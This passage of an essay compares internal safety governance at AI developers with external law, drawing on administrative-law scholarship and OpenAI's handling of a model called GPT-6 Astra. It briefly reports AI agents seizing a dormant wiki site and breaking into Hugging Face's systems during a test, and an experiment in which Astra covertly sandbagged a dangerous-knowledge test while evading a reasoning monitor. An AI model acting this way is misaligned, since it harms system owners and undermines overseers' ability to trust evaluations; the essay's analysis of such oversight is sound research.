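# Internal Safety Governance and External Law in AI Developers' Safety Decisions

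## Safety decisions at AI developers and the rules around them

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make safety decisions with effects far outside the company, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release, whether to report a user to the police, and whether to tell the public that a system has misbehaved. They make most of these decisions through internal governance, which consists of the review bodies, written standards, audits and reporting lines that an organisation uses to control its own decisions. External law, meaning statutes, regulations, court-made liability rules and their enforcement by bodies outside the organisation, increasingly covers the same questions. People disagree about which of the two produces more accurate decisions. Scholars of administrative justice have debated a similar question about public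 agencies for decades, arguing over whether good management or outside legal review does more to get individual cases right.

### Three kinds of decision

In a release decision, a developer decides whether, when and with what safeguards to deploy a model. It can release the model to everyone, offer it to a few vetted testers or keep it for its own staff, and it usually makes this decision more than once for the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate protections for research, internal use and release to customers. The main written standard for these decisions is the safety framework, a public document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. Twelve companies had issued one by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them.

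A referral decision is a developer's choice about whether to report a user to the police. The evidence is mostly what the user typed into a chatbot, and a reviewer has to judge whether it amounts to a plan. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists channels to law enforcement among possible safeguards against malicious users, along with automated monitoring, human review and account bans. Referral decisions became a public controversy after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, because OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker's account without alerting the police.

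Developers also decide what to disclose and what to fix when their systems misbehave. Since September 2026 any OpenAI employee may flag an incident to the company's safety and alignment teams, who sort cases into three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, and has set no timetable for complex ones. How a company classifies an incident can affect whether it discloses it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes how OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over a dormant German wiki site, and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the activity did not amount to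 a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Someone also has to decide when a fault is fixed and work can resume.

### Who decides: the release of GPT-6 Astra

The release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates who holds which power. On 7 August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model has Critical capability if it poses a qualitatively new kind of threat, and the duty to have safeguards then begins during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit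 unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal.

Under the framework, a finding of this sort starts when staff run automated tests, each with a warning score that the company chose in advance. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others.

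The group only advises, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which under the framework has no power to "filibuster", and it appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors can review executives' decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, including one to release a model against the group's recommendation. OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body of the board in 2024 and promised to brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee's remit covers all of OpenAI,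 including the commercial company.

Some weeks earlier, agents running on OpenAI models other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, described a two-week pause in part of the company's training, a longer hold on its largest planned training run, and a plan to revise the framework. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, because in expert-led tests the model had built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI judged in the same document that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It released the model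 on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

The people who prepare the evidence matter as much as the committees that read it, and their position at OpenAI was uncertain that summer. The Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team and moved senior staff elsewhere. A spokesperson denied this and said that research leaders for each risk area report to the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

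At Anthropic the nearest equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the company's safety framework and shares release decisions with the chief executive. Google DeepMind uses internal councils, including a Responsibility and Safety Council, to review a model's risks and the plan for handling them. Outsiders often cannot learn more than this. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and most of the frameworks did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Because the study scored only documents, a low score may reflect incomplete documentation more than poor practice.

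Many large companies also have an internal audit team, which checks the organisation's own controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates. But they found little evidence that anyone examines the governance itself, such as whether the release procedure works as written.

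### Rules from outside

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The European Union has its AI Act, with a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show compliance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these with a proposed US federal statute. Developers also face liability suits from people who blame a chatbot for an injury or a death. Some have made voluntary commitments to the US federal government, most recently in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

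### What counts as an accurate decision

A decision is accurate if it matches the result of correctly applying the governing standard to the true facts. A decision-maker can err by getting the facts wrong or by misapplying the standard. This definition takes the standard as given, but standards differ even within one company, so the same release could be correct under one OpenAI document and wrong under another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

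Wrong decisions come in two forms. A false clearance treats something dangerous as safe, and a false alarm treats something safe as dangerous.

| Decision | False clearance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Releasing a model that enables serious harm | Holding back a model that would have done none |
| Referral | Staying silent about a user who goes on to attack someone | Reporting a user who posed no danger |
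| Incident | Treating a serious fault as minor | Halting work or alarming the public over a trivial fault |

OpenAI asks for tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of real dangers that the test catches, and any danger it misses becomes a false clearance. False alarms also harm people. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems against attack.

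### The break-even rule

How sure should a decider be before acting, whether that means holding back a model, calling the police or announcing a fault? Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *C* the cost of a false clearance, both measured against the cost of the correct decision. Someone who acts makes a mistake only if there was no danger, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Someone who does nothing makes a mistake only if the danger was real, at an expected cost of *p* × *C*. Acting is the cheaper course when

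*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *p* × (*F* + *C*) > *F*, and so the rule is to act when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *C*)

Suppose delaying a harmless model costs $10 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $990 million. The break-even probability that the model is dangerous is 10 / (10 + 990), or 1 percent. If the developer estimates from the evidence that this probability is 3 percent, the expected cost is $9.7 million for delay and $29.7 million for release, so the developer should wait.

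A second decider with the same evidence might agree on the 3 percent and on the cost of delay but put the cost of a false clearance at $90 million. A company might arrive at such a figure if it counted only its own legal bills and lost customers and left out the harm to strangers. The break-even point then rises to 10 percent, so the second decider releases the model. Each decider will probably think the other has made an error, yet they agree on every fact about the model. They disagree about how much weight each kind of mistake deserves, which is a question of values. A dispute over who decides more accurately can easily be a dispute about those weights.

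Better evidence moves *p* closer to zero or one and can reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas changing the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other. This is why the power to ask for more testing matters, and why blocking more releases does not by itself show that a body judges better.

Developers seldom state how they weigh false alarms against false clearances. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none scored above 25 percent. Many thresholds rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", so the weighting has to be inferred from smaller choices. On one biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the warning level was 80 percent, the experts' consensus score. Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly and refused many of the others. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer because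 the model might know what it declined to say, which raised the score to 90 percent. With that adjustment, three of four tests came out above their warning levels, and the company treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. When OpenAI's monitoring of training raises a top-priority alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In both cases OpenAI accepts extra false alarms to avoid false clearances. A critic could call the resulting decisions inaccurate, or could prefer a different balance between the two errors.

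### Why accuracy is hard to observe

Severe harms are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A developer whose every release carried an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe would still have about a 60 percent chance of getting through fifty releases without one. Until a catastrophe occurred, its results would look the same as a careful competitor's. Harm may also arrive long after the decision. Aviation and nuclear power improved in part by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that when a harm is irreversible or global, there may be no later chance to apply the lesson. Even a disaster would not prove that the decision before it was inaccurate, because some risk remains even when a developer meets a standard to "sufficiently minimize" it.

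Developers find out about some of their false clearances but very few of their false alarms. If a developer withholds a model, no one finds out whether releasing it would have caused harm. If the police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user may never have planned one. Restricted releases are no easier to judge, because a year without incidents could mean that the safeguards worked or that no capable attacker tried.

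Testing fills part of the gap. Further tests confirmed OpenAI's early August suspicion about Astra within a month, but they established only what the model could do, leaving open whether the safeguards were enough. A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the answers Astra had spoiled, compared with nearly 100 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it tends to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

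People outside the company see even less. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators have no independent way to find out which systems a developer runs internally, what those systems can do or whether staff follow the stated procedures. Insiders know more, but they have a stake in the answers. Any comparison of internal governance with external law therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, much of it from public agencies and older industries where someone can recheck past decisions.

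### Legitimacy and fairness

Some arguments for law rest on legitimacy or fairness rather than accuracy. Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. Even if a developer got every release right, a citizen could object that an unelected private company had chosen how much danger strangers must live with. Fairness concerns how a decider treats the people affected: whether they could know the rule beforehand, whether they can answer the case against them, and whether similar cases have similar outcomes. A user may have a real complaint on each of these points even if the developer had good grounds for reporting them to the police. Fairness can also conflict with preventing harm, since a hearing that gives a suspect a fair chance to respond may use up the hours in which a warning would have been useful. The break-even point depends on the weights *F* and *C*, so someone has to choose them,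 but evidence about error rates cannot determine who should.

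## The case for internal governance

The view that good management produces more correct decisions than outside law developed in a dispute over American welfare and disability payments. The US Supreme Court had tried to make decisions about these payments more accurate by requiring court-like hearings. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, shared this aim but thought hearings were a poor way to achieve it, because an agency could improve far more decisions by checking and correcting its own work.

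### Accuracy through hearings

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments, or were about to, without a prior hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his because he refused counselling for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. After the residents sued, the city adopted a new procedure. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's continued eligibility had to discuss the doubts with the recipient and, if still unconvinced, recommend to a supervisor that the payments end. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient received a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. Recipients could get a full hearing before an independent state officer only after the payments had stopped.

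The Court found this inadequate under the Due Process Clause, which requires a fair procedure before a state takes someone's property. Recipients had to have a hearing first. The majority said the hearing had "one function only", to protect recipients against erroneous termination. They must be able to speak to the deciding official because many cannot write effectively, and because they cannot use a letter to respond to whatever point is troubling the official. They may question hostile witnesses, who might misremember or act out of malice. The official must rely only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, must give reasons, and must have had no part in the original determination. A recipient may bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one.

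The justices also compared the two kinds of error. While a hearing was pending, the state would pay some people who were not eligible and would probably never get that money back. But an eligible person who lost welfare might be unable to buy food while waiting for a decision, which the majority thought much worse. Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe, even to people who had committed fraud.

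Six years later the Court limited the principle. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He disputed this in writing, and his payments stopped without a hearing. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, named three factors that courts should weigh when they decide how much procedure the Constitution demands:

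- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any extra safeguard
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The U.S. Supreme Court weighed these factors and held that the agency could stop disability payments without a prior hearing. The government had argued that disability benefits, unlike welfare, are not based on financial need, and that the decisions depend mostly on medical evidence and seldom on whether a witness is telling the truth. Eldridge could still have a full hearing afterwards, and would receive back payment if he won.

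The opinion contains no formula, but the factors fit together in a simple one. Let *L* be the cost of a wrongful termination to the recipient, *d* the amount by which a safeguard lowers the probability of that error, and *B* the cost of the safeguard in each case. The safeguard is worth having when

*d* × *L* > *B*

If a hearing costs $300 and a wrongful termination costs the recipient $6,000, the hearing is worthwhile only if it prevents an error in more than one case in twenty. The case for hearings therefore depends heavily on how many errors they prevent, which judges are not well placed to determine. It also depends on how much weight the recipient's loss deserves. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), criticised the test for concentrating on technique and neglecting questions of value, since people disagree about what due process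 should protect.

### Checking the cases nobody appeals

*Goldberg* and *Mathews* deal with what should happen when someone contests a decision. Mashaw's 1974 article *The Management Side of Due Process* is about people who do not contest one. A hearing can correct an error only if the affected person asks for one, and most do not. New York's officials had told the Court that recipients accepted most terminations without challenge, and argued that hearings should therefore be held only after payments stopped, when fewer people would need one. But the lack of a challenge is weak evidence that a decision was right, because an appeal takes confidence, persistence and some knowledge of the system, and people who depend on welfare often have little of these to spare.

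Suppose an agency ends payments in 100,000 cases and is wrong in 10,000 of them. If one in five of the people wronged asks for a hearing, and hearings correct 80 percent of those errors, the agency corrects 1,600 mistakes and leaves 8,400. Clearer instructions or better training that cut the error rate from 10 percent to 7 percent would prevent 3,000. In general, the share of errors that hearings remove is the share of wronged people who appeal multiplied by the share of their cases that hearings correct, which is 16 percent here. Management does better whenever it removes a larger share than that. These figures are illustrative, and where nearly everyone appeals, hearings could easily remove more errors than management does.

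Appeals also rarely reveal benefits awarded by mistake, because the people who receive them have every reason to keep quiet. An agency that learned about its mistakes only from appeals would therefore hear almost entirely about wrongful denials.

Mashaw's alternative was quality assurance, in which an organisation checks a sample of its decisions against a standard, measures the error rate and corrects the causes. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had already adopted the idea. In the report supporting ACUS's recommendation, *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*, Mashaw (1973) reviewed programmes for disabled workers, veterans, injured dockworkers and poor families, and looked for principles that applied to all of them. The recommendation, which has the same title (ACUS,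 1973), sets out three connected operations. An agency first develops standards and methods for measuring whether its decisions are accurate, timely and fair. It then applies them continuously to its staff's decisions. Finally, it uses the results to identify what needs to improve.

An overall error rate is little help to a manager deciding what to fix. ACUS recommended that agencies record which office, and where appropriate which individual, made each decision, and that they separate results by type of case and stage of the process. It also wanted reviewers to assess the decision separately from the gathering of evidence and from compliance with procedure. A wrong denial might come from a misread medical report, from a file that lacked the report, or from a missed notice, and each needs a different remedy. ACUS also asked for better information on how a claimant's resources, social status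 and access to help affected the outcome, which a count of successful appeals would not provide.

A hearing may settle one person's case without removing the cause of the error. If a quality review finds that many errors come from one ambiguous instruction, the agency can rewrite the instruction and prevent the same error in thousands of future cases. ACUS still holds this view. Its 2021 *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* describes quality assurance as an internal way to find and fix problems both in individual decisions and across a whole programme.

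Mashaw also had evidence that hearings were inconsistent. *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) pointed to wide variation in how often the Social Security Administration's administrative law judges, who work inside the agency but hold independent hearings, awarded benefits. It also pointed to federal courts that reversed or sent back nearly half of the denials that reached them. *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice* (Greenberg, 1984), a hostile review by an administrative law judge, reports that individual judges reversed from 10 to 90 percent of the denials before them. If the judges at the two extremes had heard the same cases, they would have disagreed in at least 80 percent of them. Only one of them could be right each time, so their average error rate would be at least 40 percent. They heard different cases, which may explain part of the spread, but probably not all of it.

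This does not show that every programme called quality assurance works. In the same 1980 article, Mashaw complained that the Social Security Administration's own reviewers noted only fairly clear errors and looked at awards too late to correct them. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues call the turn to internal management the leading academic response to *Goldberg*, but the programme they tested at the Board of Veterans' Appeals did not improve decisions.

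### Three models of administrative justice

Mashaw's book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the disability programme, develops the argument into a theory of what makes an administrative decision acceptable. It sets out three models: bureaucratic rationality, professional treatment and moral judgment. Mashaw saw something attractive in each but thought they competed, so an agency that moved closer to one would usually give up some of what the others offered. Arvind, Halliday and Stirton (2024), in *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems*, describe how the British scholar Michael Adler later applied and refined the models.

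Under bureaucratic rationality, an agency tries to carry out the legislature's programme as accurately as possible for the money. Staff collect facts and apply detailed instructions, and a hierarchy of managers supervises them. Social Security's "grid," for example, is a table that combines a claimant's age, education, work experience and remaining physical capacity, and for many combinations it directs a finding of disabled or not disabled. At an AI developer, the closest match is deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the company has set the warning scores and defined the threshold in advance. Two competent teams should reach the same answer, and if they don't, someone can find out where they diverged.

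Professional treatment aims to serve the person. A doctor or counsellor examines the individual, forms a judgment from training and experience, and adjusts it as the relationship develops. A developer faces this kind of decision when a user seems to be suicidal. Someone with clinical training would read the whole conversation and consider what sort of help this person might accept, which an automated classifier's score could not determine. Professionals accept some inconsistency in order to respond to individuals.

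The moral judgment model is closest to *Goldberg*. It aims to fairly resolve competing claims about what someone deserves, through a hearing where each side presents its case to a neutral decider. Suppose a developer bans a user for planning violence, and the user replies that the messages were part of a novel. The user needs to know which messages led to the ban, have a chance to explain them, and get a decision from someone who did not impose the ban.

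Mashaw built his scheme for disability claims, so applying it to AI developers extends it, and the matches are rough. The post *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* suggests, from experience with automated decisions, that people sometimes expect professional treatment or moral judgment from decision-makers who are neither professionals nor judges. A user who has confided in a chatbot for months might well expect both from the company that runs it.

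Mashaw concluded that bureaucratic rationality, as the Social Security Administration practised it, was "a promising form of administrative justice". He thought managers could pursue the programme's goals without giving up too much individual fairness or democratic control, and he called the usual legal and political remedies "wrongheaded". He still wanted to borrow from the other two models. His proposed reforms included interviewing claimants when the agency reconsidered their cases, providing representation at public expense, and using panels drawn from several professions.

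Greenberg thought Mashaw's book was dangerous. Mashaw had written that administrative lawyers had a "sure instinct for the capillary", meaning that they concentrated on appeals although most decisions were never appealed. Greenberg replied that this was out of date. Between fiscal years 1981 and 1982, new claims fell by almost 22 percent while requests for hearings rose by almost 14 percent, and judges granted more than half of the appeals they heard. More importantly, he argued that published precedents could improve consistency even in cases that never reached a judge. He thought judges' decisions varied so much because the appeal system had no common standards, and that a proper hierarchy of precedent would fix this.

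Precedent weakens the numerical argument against hearings, because one appeal can then correct many decisions. A ruling that staff have misread a regulation can change every later decision under it, but a ruling that an official overlooked something in one claimant's medical file helps only that claimant. In disability cases, as in threat assessment, a great many errors are probably specific to a single case, and precedent does much less to correct those.

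### Internal norms as law

Metzger and Stack (2017), in *Internal Administrative Law*, argue that the rules a public agency writes for itself often deserve to be called law, even though they can look like mere habits that the agency may drop when they become inconvenient. They use the term "internal administrative law" for the directives, guidance and structures by which an agency binds its own staff. Examples include the manual that tells federal workplace inspectors how to carry out an inspection, the rules on whose approval a federal prosecutor needs for a wiretap, and unwritten practices that officials treat as precedents.

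Metzger and Stack start from the idea that a legal rule gives people a reason to comply whether or not they agree with it. Scholars disagree about how strong that reason must be. Metzger and Stack take a middle position, in which officials must treat the rule as binding unless they have a weighty justification for departing from it. For example, an inspector who dislikes the agency's manual follows it anyway, because superiors issued it and can enforce it. Internal rules also provide much of what people value in law. Staff and the public can learn the agency's position from them, often along with the reasons for it, and officials are more likely to treat similar cases alike.

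Metzger and Stack argue that an agency's internal rules can be law even though nobody outside the agency enforces them, because the same is true of rules that everyone accepts as law. Courts develop the common law and apply it themselves, and nobody reviews a Supreme Court justice's decision about whether to withdraw from a case because of bias. Some theorists define law more narrowly. Lon Fuller reserved the word mainly for rules that govern citizens' dealings with one another, and called orders from a superior to a subordinate "managerial direction." Edward Rubin thought that calling administration "law" would confuse people about how government works. Metzger and Stack reply that a narrower definition would leave the central institutions of modern government outside the law, with no way to judge them by its values.

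Courts alone cannot ensure that an agency's decisions are accurate. Judges see only a small and unpredictable fraction of what an agency does. In the United States they can generally review only "final" actions, so they rule on the outcome of a particular case and not on the training, supervision and paperwork that produced it. They often rule years after the event, whereas a manager is present throughout and can correct a subordinate before a decision goes out. A court's requirement also takes effect only if the agency's own instructions and supervision carry it to the people who handle cases.

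Metzger and Stack also find that court enforcement can make internal rules worse. American courts have tended to let outsiders enforce an agency's internal rule if the agency wrote it in binding terms. Agencies have responded by drafting vaguer rules and denying that these limit anyone's discretion. Safety frameworks could become vaguer for the same reason. If a court held a developer to every sentence of its framework, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to replace "staff must pause" with "staff will consider pausing", and the framework would give less guidance to the people who rely on it. *Internal Administrative Law* offers little to suggest an easy solution, since a rule that outsiders cannot enforce is also easier to ignore.

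Metzger and Stack's argument is weakest when applied to an organisation's leaders. They accept that internal rules bind leaders less clearly than subordinates, because leaders can change a policy or depart from it. OpenAI's framework has the same gap, since the chief executive need not follow the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Internal governance may therefore be less reliable for the few large decisions that executives make themselves than for routine decisions by staff.

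### Carrying the argument to AI developers

The works by Mashaw and by Metzger and Stack described above are about public agencies. The National Law Review, a legal news publication, makes part of the case for internal governance at AI developers in its analysis of the White House Accord. It notes that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that rules prescribing every safeguard could quickly become obsolete. It suggests that law might set minimum requirements for governance and leave companies to work out the technical details. The remaining steps of the argument below are inferences from the agency literature and from how developers work.

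Technical knowledge matters because deciding accurately requires knowing the facts as well as the standard. A judge who reviewed OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities would have to rely on the experts who led the tests to explain the results. A regulator could hire its own experts, but it would still depend on the developer for access to the model.

Developers also see a model before anyone else does. OpenAI went from its first public warning about Astra to release in less than a month. Eldridge's disability payments stopped after July 1972, and the Supreme Court did not decide his case until February 1976. Such a delay is bad but tolerable for a benefit that the government can repay. It is much harder to accept for a dangerous model, because people might use it to do irreversible harm before a court ruled.

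A developer can also change its standards quickly. OpenAI was planning to revise its framework within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. Legislatures and agencies rarely move that fast, and models gain new abilities every few months, so a precise rule may soon test for the wrong thing. But a company can weaken a standard as quickly as it can strengthen one, so speed makes decisions more accurate only if the people changing the standards are trying to get those decisions right.

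Internal governance can cover cases that never reach court, and this advantage is the closest parallel to Mashaw's 1974 argument. Courts hear about a developer's decision only if someone sues, and many of the people affected never will. A user whom a company wrongly reports to the police may not know how the report came about. When a company wrongly clears a case, there is usually no plaintiff until somebody is hurt. The developer has a record of every case its reviewers handled, including the ones in which they decided to do nothing.

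The three operations from 1973 are easiest to apply to decisions that a company makes in large numbers, such as whether to ban or report a user. Suppose reviewers clear 10,000 flagged conversations in a month. The company draws 400 of them at random and gives them to senior reviewers who do not know that colleagues cleared them. If the senior reviewers find eight that the company should have reported, the estimated rate of false clearance is 2 percent, or about 200 conversations that month, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4 percent. The company can estimate its errors this way before anyone complains or an attack occurs. It can then look for causes. Reviewers might be reading only the last message, or the written standard might not say how to treat threats that name no victim.

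One limit of this sampling is that senior reviewers may share the blind spots of the people they check, in which case the company measures consistency and mistakes it for accuracy. Release decisions are far too few to sample this way, though a company can still audit each one step by step, checking whether staff ran the required tests and whether the evidence for each safeguard held up. The whole argument also depends on the organisation wanting to find its own errors, which is less safe to assume of a company with a product to sell than of a benefits agency.

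### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments that comes close to Mashaw's programme in outline. The National Law Review lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, while *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) names SpaceX instead of xAI. The accord describes four layers of control but sets no dates for them. The White House published dates on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the companies.

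| Layer | What each company undertakes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
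| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls and monitoring work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee both sets of reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The internal team would do much of what ACUS recommended for benefits agencies in 1973. It would also help fill the gap in internal auditing that Gomez and colleagues found at AI developers. However, the accord does not require companies to measure how often their safety decisions are wrong, which is an important part of quality assurance. A team could therefore confirm that every control was running as designed without learning whether the design was any good.

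The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it creates no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and sets up no government certification. Its text does allow that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. The external auditor is the only layer outside the company, and the accord leaves the auditor's independence largely undefined. It doesn't specify who qualifies, what methods auditors should use or whether anyone publishes the results, and each company may choose and pay its own auditor. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

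The December dates resolve little of this, because the pledges remain voluntary and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had examined any controls.

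## The case for external rules and courts

The White House Accord leaves each company in charge of its own checks. People who favour external law see this as the basic weakness of internal governance, however well a company runs it. They argue that outsiders would decide some safety questions more accurately than the developer would and, more modestly, that insiders decide more accurately when an outsider may overrule them or make them pay. The second claim matters most for courts, which seldom decide whether a company may release a model. They usually decide afterwards whether the company was careless, and a company that expects such a judgment has a reason to take care beforehand.

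### Independence from the profit on a release

A developer earns money by releasing a model, while strangers bear much of the harm if the model is dangerous. A developer that discounts this harm will accept a higher probability of it before withholding a model. It may also misjudge that probability, because staff who hope for a launch can easily find reasons to trust a reassuring test and doubt a worrying one. An internal audit may not help much if the auditors hope for the same launch. A judge or government inspector, by contrast, earns the same salary whether or not the model is released.

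*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that companies which stand to gain from weak oversight must not write them.

Outsiders have their own interests, though. An official will probably face public blame for approving a model that later kills people, but hardly anyone will notice if the official holds back a harmless one. Outside decision-makers may therefore lean towards blocking safe models, much as developers lean towards approving dangerous ones.

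### Evidence tested by an opponent

In a developer's internal review, the people who prepare the evidence and the people who judge it are colleagues, and often nobody has the job of proving them wrong. In a lawsuit the other side has that job, and American courts let each side demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. Parents who sue over a chatbot's part in a child's death can use these powers to obtain test results and messages that the company never meant to publish.

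Two shipping cases with opinions by the federal appeals judge Learned Hand show how such questioning works. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a shipping company denied that its harbourmaster had authority to check a barge's mooring lines, but under cross-examination the harbourmaster said that this was part of his job. A barge attendant explained his absence with a story that the judges found false, and they treated the falsehood as evidence that he had no excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug captain testified that he would have turned back if he had heard the evening forecast. Hand gave this answer less weight because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning".

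This sort of testing has limits. Each side hires its own experts, who are not neutral, and a large company can outspend an injured user. A settlement may also end the case before anyone has tested the evidence.

### Standards the developer cannot rewrite

Under the law of negligence, anyone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care must pay for it. OpenAI cannot change this standard the way it can revise its own Preparedness Framework. *The T.J. Hooper*, the classic American decision on industry custom, held that a practice can be unreasonable even if most of the industry follows it. Otherwise, developers could control the standard indirectly through their own common practice.

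In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were travelling from Virginia to New York, each towing three coal barges. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey. After the weather bureau's morning broadcast, the captain of another tow had sheltered behind the breakwater, and three more tows had followed. The evening forecast was worse, but neither the *Montrose* nor the *Hooper* received it, because their radios were not working. The radios belonged to the captains, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner had done as much as most of the trade.

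The court held the tugs liable anyway. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it warned crews of dangers they could not learn about any other way. Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". That statement went further than the case needed. As Hand observed, the trade had no settled custom about radios, and some owners had thought them necessary, so the court could simply say that those owners were right.

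Suppose one developer monitors its models for signs that someone is using them in a cyberattack, and its competitors do not. On Hand's reasoning, a court could find the competitors careless even though most of the industry had made the same choice. It could also treat the cautious developer's conduct as evidence of what a prudent company would do. Hand relied on the conduct of the captains who had taken shelter, whom he regarded as impartial experts because they had acted on their opinion at the time. A judge who knows little about seamanship or AI can learn from what careful competitors did.

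### The Hand formula

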